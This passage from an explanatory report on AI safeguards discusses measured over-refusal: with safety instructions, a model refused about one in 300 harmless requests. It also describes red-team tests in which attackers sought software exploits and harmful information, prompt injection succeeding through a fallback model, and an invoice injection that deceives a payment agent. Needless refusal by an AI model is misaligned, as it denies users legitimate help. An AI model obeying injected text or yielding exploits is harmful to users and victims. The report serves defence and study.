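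The fallback may also have made prompt injection easier. In the stronger Shade test without probes, about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though those requests may have contained weaker attacks, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

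The classifiers held up well against misuse in outside tests. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on known software flaws. It never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone, but it obtained a working attack in four sessions where a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. An automated attacker from Gray Swan tried to extract information on 100 harmful and 100 borderline questions, and got useful answers to two, both borderline.

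Giving the model safety instructions involves a similar trade-off. In tests without classifiers or standing instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmful help on 5.3% of prohibited requests and refused no harmless requests on sensitive subjects. With the safety instructions used on Anthropic's website, the harmful share fell about tenfold, to 0.5%, but the model refused 0.34% of the harmless requests, or about one in 300. A better model can improve both rates, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did so compared with GPT-5.6 Sol.

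### Predicting failures that no test has seen

Even without a deliberate attack, a widely used model receives so many requests that some will expose failures that never appeared in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a way to estimate this risk before release. They estimate each query's probability of producing a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of recording only whether it produced one. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows.

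Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance. Asking each of the 10,000 queries once would probably produce no failures. But if the trend continues, ten million queries will include one that produces dangerous instructions nearly every time.

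The rule of three is much less informative here. 10,000 queries without a failure imply only that the failure rate is probably below 0.03%, which would still allow 3,000 failures in ten million queries.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, and for behaviours as different as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. Such forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones. An attacker's queries don't, so the first serious failure could come much sooner than predicted.

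### Making attacks slower and less useful

Developers can reply that the model's own failure rate isn't what matters. If they limit who can use a model and how often, watch for misuse and fix flaws quickly, the harm can stay low even though some attacks would work.

Monitoring works much better if new accounts are hard to get. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success, and each failed try has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. An attacker with one account then has only a 17% chance of succeeding before losing it, compared with near certainty if nobody is watching and the attacker can keep trying. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 84%.

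A daily limit on tries also gives the developer more time to notice them. At ten tries a day, a hundred tries take ten days. Fixing a working jailbreak quickly limits its reuse. If people use it 1,000 times a day, fixing it in one day instead of thirty prevents 29,000 uses.

The leading companies combine these measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists classifiers, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report flaws, intelligence about attackers and rapid responses to jailbreaks. Anthropic judges the remaining risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe "low but still not negligible". OpenAI combines refusals and classifiers with later checks for abuse and action against the people responsible. Access can also depend on the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, while organisations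 have to apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity.

Monitoring can also help determine how serious a reported flaw is. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic said some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only public information, according to SecurityWeek. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material. This is Anthropic's own account, and such a review can find only misuse that the company recognises.

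These measures can't help much if one success is enough for a catastrophe, because any repair would come too late. They also don't stop someone who has downloaded a model and can attack it in private, with no limit on tries. With prompt injection, the attacker may not have an account to close, since the victim's own agent opens the document containing the attack.

A company can still limit what a deceived agent is able to do. The $50 cap suggested earlier, above which a payment needs an employee's approval, works against random errors. But a fraudster with an invoice that always deceives the agent could send it 1,000 times and collect $50,000. To limit the loss from an attack, the company also needs a cap on total unapproved payments, enforced by ordinary software that the text of an invoice can't override.
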